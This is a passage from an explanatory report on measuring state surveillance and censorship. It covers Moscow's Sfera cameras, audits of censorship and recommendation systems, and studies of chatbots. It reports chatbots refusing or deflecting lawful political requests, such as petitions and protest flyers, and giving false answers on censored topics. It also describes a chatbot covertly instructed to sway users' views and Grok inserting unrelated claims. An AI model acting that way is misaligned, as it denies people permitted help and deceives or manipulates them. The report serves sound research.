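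The app also gives some indication of how much AI was involved. CETC said in 2016 that it would build a program to predict terrorism from people's everyday behaviour, but much of what Human Rights Watch found was simple conditional rules, such as an instruction to investigate if the driver was not the car's registered owner. Human Rights Watch could not tell what else the central system did. On this evidence, AI helped recognise faces and number plates, but much of the sorting needed only ordinary software and a very large number of officials to follow up the alerts.

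### Moscow's cameras in court files

Moscow's facial recognition network is easier to study because Russian courts have handled many cases against protesters, but sources disagree about basic figures. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) says more than 3,500 cameras had been installed in the city by May 2017. *How the Russian state uses cameras against protesters* (2022), by OVD-Info, an independent Russian group that monitors repression, gives the same figure for cameras connected to a central data store. The city announced a network of 160,000 cameras in 2017, of which just over 3,000 had facial recognition. By September 2020, according to the Court, all of Moscow's roughly 175,000 cameras had it. A dataset that mixed up installed, connected and face-recognising cameras could badly misstate the network's growth.

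OVD-Info counted at least 454 detentions in 2021 in which police came for people after a protest had ended. Of these, 363 followed a single day of rallies in April in support of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Yet it found only six first-instance rulings that year under the main protest law that mentioned facial recognition or something similar, and in four of them the defence raised it.

Other traces were more common. Some files contained a still from a street camera beside a passport photo, with a similarity score. The score for one student activist, who was wearing a medical mask, was 77.87 per cent. Seven more rulings mentioned PARSIV, a video analysis module that the police use. A search for only the words "facial recognition" would have missed all seven. Video footage alone is weaker evidence, because officers may know a prominent activist by sight. It is stronger evidence when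 police quickly find many previously unknown people.

Reuters' *Court cases that used Russian surveillance as evidence* summarises a larger review of more than 2,000 Moscow cases. Cameras played an important part in the arrests of hundreds of protesters, but only a few cases directly mentioned an algorithm. About 90 per cent of the 153 appeals against guilty verdicts failed.

Court files stop being useful when police shift from punishing protest to preventing it. For the Reuters investigation *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent*, Masri interviewed 29 people whom police had stopped in the Moscow metro. All but one understood from the officers that facial recognition had flagged them, and at least 14 heard officials mention Sfera, the metro's video analytics system. The police charged none of the 29, but at least 12 had to sign a promise not to protest or an acknowledgement of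 a warning. Those papers are probably the best official record of what happened.

Masri cites OVD-Info data showing at least 141 preventive detentions in 2022, on public holidays and at other times when the authorities expected protests. Masri dates the practice to the months after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but Reuters' *Face control* (2021) describes an earlier case. In January 2021, police stopped Georgy Malets, a photo blogger, in the metro while he was on his way to a rally.

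All 29 of Masri's interviewees were critical of the Kremlin, and seven said police told them the purpose was to stop them protesting. This is good evidence that Sfera was used politically, but it cannot show what share of its alerts were political, because Masri did not interview a random sample of the people it flagged. The officers themselves may not know whether an alert was political. The International Press Institute's *Russia facial recognition software used to target journalists* describes a reporter whose arresting officers could say only that Sfera had flagged him.

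### How a court inferred what no document recorded

On 23 August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist facing prison for peaceful protests. Police found pictures of Glukhin on a public Telegram channel. By 26 August they had his name and address, and on 30 August they arrested him at a metro station. A Moscow court fined him 20,000 roubles, about 283 euros, for not notifying the authorities of a solo demonstration using a "quickly (de)assembled object".

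Glukhin said that police had used facial recognition twice, first to identify him from the pictures and then to find him in the metro. No official document confirmed this, and Russian law did not require the police to keep a record. The European Court of Human Rights accepted his account for several reasons. The pictures contained nothing that named him, but police identified him in less than two days, and their report did not explain how. He said the arresting officers had told him about the cameras. When the Court asked, the Russian government did not deny using facial recognition, but cited a decree requiring metro cameras that could identify "target persons". The Court read this response as an implicit admission. Many other protesters had also reported being identified in this way.

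The Court ruled unanimously in July 2023 that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to private life and freedom of expression, and awarded him 9,800 euros in damages. It also found that using facial recognition on peaceful protesters "could have a chilling effect", but did not measure whether it had deterred anyone from protesting.

Researchers can use most of this reasoning, but they should be more careful about treating the government's silence as evidence. A court can hold a state's refusal to answer a direct question against it. Many governments, however, refuse to answer any question about policing, including about systems they do not have. The speed of the identification is better evidence, although an acquaintance could also have recognised Glukhin on Telegram. A stronger test would compare many cases to see whether police began identifying unknown protesters faster once the cameras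 were connected.

### Boastful vendors and secret buyers

Vendors have an obvious reason to exaggerate. Rostec, a Russian state defence company, became a part-owner of NtechLab in 2018. Rostec's head said that about 500 cameras running NtechLab's software had led to around 180 detentions during that year's World Cup. CETC has also talked of predicting terrorism, which sounds much more advanced than the rules in its app.

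The same companies have reason to say less when a journalist asks about repression. An executive of VisionLabs told Masri that he knew of no use of its technology in the metro beyond the voluntary payment system, although Moscow's transport department had announced that Sfera used it. He also said that VisionLabs supplied the city through a third party he would not name, so a search for contracts with VisionLabs as the supplier could find nothing. But the contracts that Moscow published in 2022 named the company's product, Luna Platform, along with software from three other firms. Searching for product names as well as companies is an easy way to find such indirect sales.

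Secret purchases lower the count of surveillance systems, and vendors' exaggerations raise it. Suppose that 30 of a country's 50 cities have a working system. Vendors claim 45, because they include trials that ended and contracts that fell through. Public notices show only 12, because most cities buy through a telephone company. The average of the two is 28.5, which is close to 30 only by luck. The next year the government classifies all such purchases, and vendors announce five more cities. The count from notices drops to zero and the vendors' count rises to 50, though 30 cities still have a working system.

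No formula could recover the 30 from those two totals. Researchers would do better to pick cities at random, including some on neither list, and check what is there. If they found working systems in six of ten cities, they would estimate 30 for the whole country. With a sample that small, the true figure could easily be 20 or 40, but the estimate would not depend on how much vendors boast or how much the government publishes.

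### Six systems compared

Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, brought many of these sources together to compare six AI systems. They examined each at ten stages of its life: the original idea, its public justification, procurement, development, integration with other systems, testing, rollout, oversight, safeguards and current state. The amount of public information varied widely:

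| System | Country | Purpose | Model and training data | How it was tested | Oversight and safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety | United States | Reads number plates | Little | Little | Some |
| Facial recognition vans | Britain | Identify suspects in the street | Little | Some | Some |
| SlimmeCheck | Netherlands | Screened welfare applications for fraud | Most | Some | Some |
| Lavender | Israel | Picked military targets in Gaza | Little | Little | Least |
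| Joint Operations Platform | China | Flags people in Xinjiang | Little | Little | Least |
| Sfera | Russia | Recognises faces in the metro | Little | Little | Least |

Sania and colleagues found many of the same features that make repression easier in both democracies and autocracies, though they had expected large differences. For example, the American, British, Chinese and Russian systems all combine data from many sources, and weak rules were common. Centralised systems such as Sfera escape control because the agencies running them answer to few outsiders. Flock's cameras, spread across more than 6,000 American cities, escape control because police forces, businesses and residents' associations all use them and nobody is clearly responsible for the whole network.

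Flock's search logs are weaker evidence of use, including political use, than they should be. Police have to log a reason for each search, but investigations found that the reasons were often too vague for an audit to reveal much. SlimmeCheck had better records. Amsterdam dropped it after a series of bias audits, and officials cited test results showing that it did worse than the existing process.

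The comparison does not show that these democracies repress dissent as much as China or Russia. Sania and colleagues looked for features that enable repression and left those that restrain it for later work. They also chose only systems with enough public documentation in English, which excluded the most secret ones. Their account of Sfera needs checking against the reporting on it. They describe Sfera as a payment system and say that the 141 people detained in 2022 had taken part in protests. Masri reports that the payment system is a separate one, called Face Pay, and that police detained the 141 preventively. A researcher who relied on the first account would record the detentions as punishment for protesting rather than as prevention.

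Investigators have published more technical detail about the Xinjiang platform than about Flock's cameras, so openness did not simply follow the type of government. Sania and colleagues think such differences probably reflect how well each system is governed, but investigators' effort matters too. Much of the detail on Xinjiang exists because someone obtained the app and paid a security company to reverse-engineer it. Any comparison between countries should record how closely each system has been investigated, or the least investigated systems will appear to be the least intrusive.

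## Testing what people are shown and steered towards

Researchers can test a website from outside to find out what it hides or promotes, even if its users have noticed nothing. They send it the same request several times, changing one condition at a time, and compare the results. The method works for blocked pages, deleted posts, recommended videos and chatbot answers. It can show that a system treats two requests differently, but it seldom shows why.

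### Finding what has disappeared

Tests for blocked websites compare what happens when a volunteer's phone or computer inside the country and a computer abroad request the same list of pages. If a page loads abroad but fails inside the country, the authorities may be blocking it, but the volunteer may also have a poor connection. It helps to repeat the test on several networks and look at how the page fails. A government notice in place of the page is hard to mistake for a fault, but a page that never finishes loading could be caused by blocking or a bad connection.

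Network tests miss posts that censors delete from a site that still loads. In a 2013 study of China, Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts showed how to find these posts. They downloaded millions of posts from nearly 1,400 social media services before censors could delete them, then went back to see which had vanished. Censors mostly removed posts connected with collective action, including some that supported the government, and left plenty of harsh criticism of the government online.

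Some posts vanish because their authors delete them or a spam filter catches them, so a removal rate needs a comparison. If 8 per cent of posts about a planned march disappear within a week, and 3 per cent of posts about football do, the difference of five percentage points needs explaining, and part of it may come from frightened authors deleting their own posts. The method also misses anything that censors stop before publication. For a second study, in 2014, the three researchers therefore opened accounts on 100 Chinese sites and submitted their own posts, choosing at random which text went to which site. They also set up a social media site, hired Chinese firms to install the usual censorship software, and used its documentation and customer support to learn how it worked.

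Test posts carry a risk that downloading does not. If a site requires a local phone number, the police may contact the person who lends one, so the researchers need to work out who would be held responsible for each account before they post anything.

### Fear, friction and flooding

In *Censored* (2018), Roberts distinguishes three ways censorship affects people. Fear deters them with the threat of punishment. The other two steer them. Friction makes information slower or harder to get, and flooding buries it under other material.

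Friction is the hardest of the three for its targets to notice. Fear works only on people who know about the threat, and flooding puts material on the screen that readers may learn to recognise. Friction looks like an ordinary internet fault. When a page loads slowly or a search returns nothing useful, most people read something else and forget about it. Determined readers can still get through, which makes the control look weaker than it is.

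A test for friction therefore has to measure effort as well as access. Suppose a foreign news site takes 2 seconds to load abroad and 9 seconds inside the country, while a weather site in the same data centre takes 2 seconds abroad and 3 inside. Distance and poor cables probably account for one second of the news site's 7-second delay, which leaves six unexplained. If the 9-second wait makes 30% of readers give up, a test that recorded only whether the page loaded would still detect no censorship.

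### Auditing a ranking system

Recommended videos and search results are harder to test because there is no correct version to compare them with. Researchers use software to run test accounts, often called sock puppets, that imitate ordinary users.

Suppose researchers suspect that a video app shows people in the capital fewer videos in support of a strike planned there. They could test this as follows:

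1. Create 40 accounts with the same age, language and type of phone, and have them follow and watch the same things for a week.
2. Change one attribute. Twenty accounts connect from the capital and twenty from another city.
3. Decide on the outcome before collecting any data. Here it is the number of videos supporting the strike among the next 500 recommendations.
4. Run all the accounts at the same hours, so that breaking news affects both groups equally.
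5. Repeat everything on a comparison platform that the government does not control.

The accounts in the other city get an average of 10 videos supporting the strike, and those in the capital get 5. Suppression could explain the gap, but so could the capital's football team reaching a cup final that week. Ranking systems usually recommend what similar people nearby are watching, so football videos could have displaced some of the strike videos.

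| Average per 500 videos | Other city | Capital, if football explains the gap | Capital, if the app demotes the strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 50 | 275 | 50 |
| Supporting the strike | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Opposing the strike | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Everything else | 434 | 217 | 439 |

The chosen outcome is the same in both of the capital's columns. The videos *opposing* the strike distinguish the two explanations, because football would displace videos from both sides equally.

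Even the last column could have an innocent cause. People in the capital may be annoyed that the strike will stop their trains and swipe past videos that support it, so the app offers fewer of those videos to everyone there. The comparison platform helps account for this. If its accounts get 10 supportive videos in the other city and 8 in the capital, local taste might explain two of the original five, leaving three unexplained.

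Each account's early recommendations influence its later ones, so precision depends on the number of accounts. If accounts in the same group typically differ from their average by about 4 videos, the gap of five videos has a standard error of 1.3 and is unlikely to be chance. The remaining gap of three combines the noise from both platforms and has a standard error of 1.8, so chance could easily have produced it. With 60 accounts in each of the four groups, that standard error would fall to about 1.0.

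Two audits of TikTok show what can go wrong. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) trained its accounts on left-leaning and right-leaning channels matched by type and number of followers. In a pilot, passively watching partisan videos was not enough to make TikTok personalise the accounts' feeds politically. Without that pilot, researchers might have compared two groups of accounts that TikTok was not treating differently and concluded that it favours neither side. Small details can also reveal location, so *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) matched each account's internet address, language and time zone.

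The largest of these audits, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), ran 323 experiments in Texas, New York and Georgia, and its accounts viewed about 394,000 videos. Accounts that started with Republican videos got about 11.8 per cent more recommendations for their own side than Democratic accounts did, while Democratic accounts got about 7.5 per cent more recommendations for the opposing side than Republican accounts did. With that many runs the imbalance is probably real, but it is weak evidence that anyone intended it. Republican videos may have held viewers' attention better that year. *AutoLike* (2025) cites an earlier finding that TikTok personalised its content 30 to 50 per cent of the time, mostly in response to likes and follows, so ordinary personalisation could plausibly produce a gap of this size.

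Comparing one platform with another is useful only if the conditions are otherwise similar. In *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026), political posts made up about 9.7 per cent of one test account's TikTok feed and 41 per cent of another's Instagram feed. But the TikTok account followed German politics in early 2025, and the Instagram account followed American politics in the months before a presidential election, so the difference is very weak evidence about the two companies.

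### What chatbots refuse to discuss

Chatbots are easier to test than video feeds because a new session has no viewing history and researchers can send the same words to every model. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, usually in 100 separate conversations each. The questions covered events that Chinese censors had suppressed on social media, topics from Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked.

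BaiChuan refused to answer 60 per cent of the questions it was asked in Chinese, DeepSeek about 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. No model from outside China refused more than 2.8 per cent. The Chinese models also tended to give more completely wrong answers. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. A user who had never heard of Liu would have had no reason to suspect censorship.

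Pan and Xu also checked some innocent explanations. If Chinese-language training data caused the refusals, asking in English should have removed most of the gap, but language mattered much less than where the developer was based. If the Chinese models were simply less capable, the gap should have persisted on less sensitive topics, but it was much smaller on 30 such questions. ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only one of the four released before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. That is consistent with regulation increasing refusals, but it is only one model, and its academic origins might also explain why it refused less.

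Comparisons between countries' models rest on very few models. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, compared four Chinese and four American models and found that the Chinese ones were 18 points more averse to political requests in particular. But randomly shuffling the national labels produced a gap at least that large 24 per cent of the time. Their better test kept the model the same and changed the place, using 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as petitions, in versions that differed only in the names of the cities and the government.

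| Refusals of requests in English | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86% | 24% | 29% |
| Four American models | 23% | 0% | 0.3% |

A generally cautious model would have refused at similar rates in all three columns. The Chinese models also refused requests to organise people (60 per cent) more often than requests to express an opinion (33 per cent), even when the activity supported the government. King, Pan and Roberts had found the same priority among China's human censors. The models were less tolerant of plain criticism than those censors, however, and refused 42 per cent of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone.

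Counting refusals can badly understate the control. In Chinese, 23 per cent of the Chinese models' answers to political requests deflected the user, for example towards official channels, compared with 2 per cent in English. An audit should therefore record whether the user got the help she asked for. Refusal counts can also overstate the control. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found very high refusal rates for questions in Russian about political figures in the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT, but it warns that some apparent refusals, across the models tested, only meant that the model lacked information about the politician.

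Refusal rates also depend heavily on the questions. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) put DeepSeek's refusal rate between July and September 2025 at 2.5 per cent in English and 2.7 per cent in Chinese. Both are less than a tenth of Pan and Xu's figure, probably because its questions covered a much wider range of social issues. Its repeated testing is still worth copying, because sending a model the same questions every two weeks would show whether its answers changed just after a new law or a protest.

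American models can reproduce restrictions that no law imposes on their users. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), published by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, reports a March 2026 test of ten models from six companies. Researchers asked in English, from an internet address in Australia, for a protest flyer or a satirical limerick about leaders and institutions in ten places, and repeated each prompt five times. The models refused 34 per cent of requests for Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, and 14 per cent for Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States.

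Refusal rates varied widely around the average. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, reports that two models refused none of these requests. One of Anthropic's Claude models refused all five flyers about Xi Jinping but produced all five about Donald Trump. The Oversight Board could not determine the cause. Some models cited local laws or company policies, but models' explanations of their own behaviour are unreliable, and the policies did not seem to apply to leaders of freer countries. A developer worried about users' safety could produce this pattern without any contact from a government.

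### State media in chatbots' answers

Governments can also influence chatbots through the text that companies train them on. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset, for long passages that overlapped with articles the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64 per cent of the Chinese part and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. The share was as high as 24 per cent among documents mentioning certain leaders and institutions.

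They then asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and English and had people compare the answers without knowing which was which. For GPT-3.5, the raters judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75 per cent of the time. On questions that were not about China, they chose the Chinese answer about half the time, as expected by chance. When another model did the judging, the figure ranged from 69 per cent for Claude Sonnet to 88 per cent for Claude Opus. Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders, models tended to be more favourable to governments in the local language where the press was less free.

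Chinese-language writing might favour China even without state control, so a difference between a model's answers in Chinese and in other languages doesn't prove that state control caused it. Waight and colleagues therefore gave extra training to Llama 2, an open model that had seen little Chinese. After training on 6,400 state-scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. Training on ordinary Chinese web pages or unscripted state news also made its answers more favourable, but by less. This makes state media a plausible cause of the commercial models' slant, although nobody outside the companies knows how closely the experiment resembles the way those models were trained. Waight and colleagues think the influence so far has been indirect and unintended.

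A second dataset shows how such influence can grow without any government doing more. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, found 118 million state media articles in web data used for training. Among those in English, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025. Much of the recent rise came from independent public broadcasters blocking the programs that collect training data. State media of all kinds fell from 0.36 to 0.19 per cent of English pages. The risk is greater in smaller languages, such as Uyghur, where state media supply 17.8 per cent of pages.

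Li and colleagues also had models consult state media before answering questions about territorial disputes, and the models' answers moved towards the claims of the country whose media they had consulted. An audit should therefore test a chatbot with web search both on and off, because a slant that appears only with search comes from the pages the chatbot finds.

### How far chatbots move opinions

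Slanted answers matter politically only if they change what people think or do. In Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 76,977 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 models instructed to persuade them. One version of GPT-4o moved opinions by almost 12 points on a 100-point scale. In the experiment that surveyed people again a month later, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

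Opinions about candidates are harder to shift. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes an experiment with more than 2,300 Americans before the 2024 election. Supporters of Kamala Harris moved almost four points towards Trump after about six minutes with a pro-Trump chatbot, and Trump supporters moved about 2.3 points towards Harris. Roughly a third of the effect lasted a month, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the study. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizeable effects on behaviour, such as signing petitions.

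All these participants had agreed to a political conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something much closer to steering. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Another group used a normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

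The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on a specific proposal, those shifts would be about 1 and 21 percentage points, and the smaller one could be due to chance. The covert chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more opportunities. Users became slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it.

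This is the best evidence so far that secretly instructing a chatbot is a weak way to change minds, but it only partly applies to an authoritarian state. An American who finds a chatbot pushy can switch to another, whereas an authoritarian government can block the alternatives. The experiment also tested the effect of adding arguments, not of leaving information out. A chatbot that never mentions a protest doesn't have to find a chance to bring up a subject, and it gives the user nothing to be suspicious of.

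### The hypernudge

A nudge changes how choices are presented without forbidding any of them or making them much more expensive, as when a canteen puts fruit at eye level. The legal scholar Karen Yeung introduced the term *hypernudge* in 2017 for a nudge that software keeps adjusting to the individual, based on how that person responded to earlier prompts. The software also uses other people's responses, so when a prompt works on one person, it can try the same prompt on similar people.

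On the day of a rally, a map app might tell one woman that the 30-minute journey there will take 50 minutes. If she sets out anyway, it might offer her a cinema discount on the way, and if she ignores that, it might suggest that a friend is nearby. Another user might see only the false journey time, because he usually gives up at that point. Neither would have received a threat, and they would describe different but ordinary afternoons.

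Such a system could pass a standard audit. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot argued for basic income with opponents and against it with supporters. If an auditor had used 50 test accounts with each view, and the chatbot had leaned three points towards the opposite side each time, the average slant would have been zero. New accounts with no history might have revealed nothing either. An auditor therefore needs accounts with different known opinions and has to report the results for each group separately. The accounts should also run long enough for the system to react to what they do.

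It is also unclear how much personalisation adds. Hackenburg and colleagues found that giving a model information about the person increased its effect by only about 0.4 points on average. But they tested arguments in a single conversation, so their result is little evidence about the effect of personalisation in a hypernudge, which can also change the timing and the available options.

### What governments are known to do, and what would show intent

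Governments openly steer whole populations with measures that treat everyone in much the same way. China's 2023 rules require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and Pan and Xu cite regulators' own reports that companies made their models better at blocking politically sensitive content during a 2025 campaign. Vesteinsson reports that Russian authorities kept state-approved websites available during internet shutdowns.

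A hypernudge against dissent is technically possible, since advertisers and video apps already use most of its components. None of the audits described here documents a government running one. Most could not have detected one, because they used new accounts or chatbot sessions with no history, so the lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring.

The best evidence of intent would be an order, a chatbot's hidden instructions, or a record of the goal engineers had set for the software. Companies sometimes admit to a change. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations, and its developer, xAI, acknowledged that someone had altered its software. Researchers could not have told from the outputs alone whether this was a fault.

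Without documents, researchers can look for a pattern that commercial motives would not produce. For the map app, they could have 50 test accounts ask for directions to the rally and 50 ask for directions to a concert next door at the same hour. Suppose the app offers a discount elsewhere to 30 accounts in the first group and 6 in the second, but to only 6 in each group after the rally is over. Traffic cannot explain the difference, because both groups were going to the same street. On the scale used for warnings and restrictions, the political motive would be *inferred*. The company might still have acted on its own to avoid trouble with the police, and only a document or a witness could show that officials had asked for the discounts.

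## Measuring self-censorship

An audit can test only material that exists, such as posts, videos and answers, so it misses posts that people thought of but decided not to write. To measure self-censorship, researchers have to ask people for their opinions in a way that makes it safe to answer honestly, or compare what people did before and after a moment when speaking suddenly seemed riskier.

### List experiments

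A person who fears the state may also lie to a pollster. A list experiment lets her answer without revealing her own view. Researchers randomly split respondents into two groups. They show the control group four harmless statements and ask how many each person agrees with, but not which ones. The other group sees the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the president".

Suppose the control group agrees with 1.90 statements on average and the other group with 2.55. The groups differ only in the extra statement, so the difference of 0.65 means that an estimated 65 per cent of people support the president. If 85 per cent claim to support him when an interviewer asks directly, the 20-point gap, taken at face value, means that one person in five is falsifying a preference.

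The estimate assumes that people count the four harmless statements the same way whether or not the list includes the fifth. It also assumes that they count the fifth honestly, which they may not do if the total would reveal their opinion. A respondent who agrees with none of the five would have to answer zero, and the interviewer would then know she does not support the president. Researchers therefore try to include at least one harmless statement that almost everyone agrees with.

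The method needs many respondents because variation in people's answers about the harmless statements adds noise. If individual totals typically differ from the average by about one statement, a survey of 1,600 people gives a margin of error of about 10 points. A direct question to the same 1,600 people has a margin of less than 2 points. The true gap in the example could therefore be from about 10 to 30 points. Cutting the method's margin to 3 points would take about 17,000 respondents.

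A large gap between direct answers and list estimates may have nothing to do with fear, as Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023) found in Russia in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*. In January 2015, people who saw a list of three politicians supported 1.11 of them on average, and people whose list also included Vladimir Putin supported 1.92. The difference put Putin's support at 81 per cent, close to the 86 per cent from a direct question. When they repeated the experiment in late 2020 and 2021, the list estimates were 9 to 23 points below the direct answers. The opposition leader Alexei Navalny had recently been poisoned and then jailed, but the larger gap did not necessarily mean that Russians had become more afraid to criticise Putin.

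But Frye and colleagues had also run placebo lists, with politicians about whom Russians had little reason to lie. Support for Fidel Castro was 34 per cent when estimated from the lists and 56 per cent when people were asked directly. For the long-dead Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, the figures were 39 and 61 per cent. These gaps probably arose because people undercount when a list gets longer, which researchers call artificial deflation, since it is unlikely that a fifth of Russians were pretending to admire Castro.

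The placebo also helps to interpret the results from June 2022, four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine:

| | Direct question | List experiment | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putin | 84% | 63% | 21 points |
| Castro | 54% | 40% | 14 points |

Subtracting Castro's gap from Putin's leaves 7 points, with a combined margin of error of about 12, so preference falsification could have been anywhere from zero to nearly 20 points. The lists reduced both men's estimated support by about a quarter. If deflation grows with popularity, it may explain Putin's whole gap without any effect from fear. Frye and colleagues judge that Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested, though they cannot rule out some exaggeration.

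They recommend a placebo list for any such study of a politician. In the first example, a placebo gap of 15 points would shrink the president's 20-point gap to 5 points. List experiments can still help compare groups, such as residents of provinces with and without a new camera network, if deflation affects both groups equally.

### Unanswered questions

Looking at which questions people skip in existing surveys is much cheaper. The political scientists Xiaoxiao Shen and Rory Truex did this with the World Values Survey, which covers many countries. They subtracted the share of people who did not answer politically neutral questions from the share who did not answer questions about confidence in the government, democracy and human rights. If 12 per cent skip the sensitive questions and 4 per cent skip the neutral ones, a country's self-censorship index is 0.08. The subtraction is meant to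 remove people who skip questions because they have no opinion.

Shamaileh (2024), in *On the measurement of preference falsification using nonresponse rates*, objects that refusing to answer is also revealing, since few supporters of a government would claim not to know whether they trust it. A critic who is slightly afraid may say "don't know", but one who is very afraid will praise the government. In Shamaileh's model, each person compromises between her true opinion and the answer the government wants:

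answer = (fear × approved answer + honesty × true opinion) ÷ (fear + honesty)

Suppose the scale runs from 1, no confidence in the government, to 5, a great deal, with "don't know" in the middle at 3. A critic's true opinion is 1, and her need to be honest has a weight of 0.5. If her fear has a weight of 0.1, the formula gives 1.7, and she chooses the nearest answer, which is mild criticism. If her fear has a weight of 0.5, the formula gives 3, so she says she doesn't know. At a fear weight of 0.9, it gives 3.6, and she expresses mild support. The number of unanswered questions therefore rises and then falls as fear grows.

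Shamaileh simulated 2,000 countries with the same mix of true opinions. Three of them scored 0.042 on the index, including a very repressive one where about 42 per cent of true opinions were critical but nobody expressed any criticism. Real surveys contain similar cases. In Uzbekistan, fewer than 3 per cent of respondents said they lacked confidence in the government, and fewer than 2 per cent skipped the question. In Pakistan in 2001, many people skipped the question, but more than half said they had little or no confidence. The index makes people in Pakistan look more afraid to speak than people in Uzbekistan.

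The simulated result depends on treating "don't know" as halfway between criticism and praise. Shamaileh accepts that where a government punishes only open criticism, silence is safe, and the rate of unanswered questions could be a reasonable guide to fear. A high rate is therefore worth investigating, but a low rate isn't evidence that people speak freely. Asking about subjects on which the government has taken no clear position may also help, because respondents then have no approved answer to copy.

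Survey answers can depend heavily on who respondents think is asking. *The Autocratic Trust Bias* used surveys of more than 140,000 people in 36 African countries and found bias in the answers of respondents who believed the government had commissioned the survey. Those respondents may also differ from the rest in education or politics, so the comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment would be. Still, researchers can easily ask respondents at the end of a survey who they think sent the interviewer, then check whether the results change when they exclude those who name the government.

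### An experiment in Kazakhstan

*Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2026) tested the effect of surveillance by reminding some respondents of it in an online survey of 5,025 people in Kazakhstan in November 2023. Less than two years earlier, the authorities had put down mass protests, killing hundreds. Kazakhs have to register their SIM cards with an identity document, and for about three weeks in 2019 the government made people install a certificate that could decrypt their internet traffic.

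Karpa randomly split the respondents into three groups. One group read only the standard instructions. The second also read that the government might be able to access information about their online activity, and the third also read that encryption kept their answers confidential. Karpa then asked everyone whether four things were justified: taking part in protests for political change, helping Russia to avoid Western sanctions, Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and working more than 50 hours a week. Karpa measured self-censorship as the share of respondents who chose "prefer not to answer".

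About 30 per cent of the control group declined to answer each of the three political questions. The reminder about surveillance raised that share by 3.3 percentage points on average. It had no effect on responses to the question about working hours, so it had not made people reluctant to answer questions in general. Most of the effect came from the question about protests, and the effects on the other two political questions were too small to be confident about.

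Opponents of the invasion were more likely than supporters to fall silent after the reminder. The share answering "not justified" fell by about 4 points, while the share answering "justified" rose by about 1. Among those who gave an opinion, support for the invasion was therefore 37 per cent in the control group and 40 per cent after the reminder. That difference could be due to chance, but it illustrates how poll results can change without anyone lying or changing their mind.

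The reminder had a much larger effect on people who followed foreign media (6.1 points) than on everyone else (0.9 points). Karpa attributes this difference to better-informed people knowing which subjects are dangerous. But followers of foreign media were about 12 points less likely to decline a question to begin with, so the others may already have been so cautious that a reminder could hardly make them more so. Karpa acknowledges that the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

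The promise of encryption made no measurable difference in the experiment. Karpa's *Surveillance Silences the Informed* suggests that people may not have believed the promise, given the government's record of intercepting encrypted traffic. Researchers running other surveys should expect the same problem, because assuring people that their answers are confidential may not make them more honest.

Surveillance probably silences more than 3.3 per cent of Kazakhs. That figure is the effect of a short text on people who already live under surveillance, and some of the 30 per cent who declined to answer even without the reminder were probably censoring themselves too. Karpa's measure also counts anyone who gave a false answer as having spoken. Karpa recruited people through social media advertisements, which the most fearful people probably never clicked on, and only 5,025 of the 28,201 who took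 part finished and passed the quality checks.

### Reading and posting before and after a known change

Researchers can measure self-censorship without asking people questions if they know when the risk of speaking changed, or when people first learned about it. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, which revealed existing internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, found that traffic to Wikipedia articles on privacy-sensitive topics fell immediately and significantly. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest, 2025) cites this drop as an example of a chilling effect.

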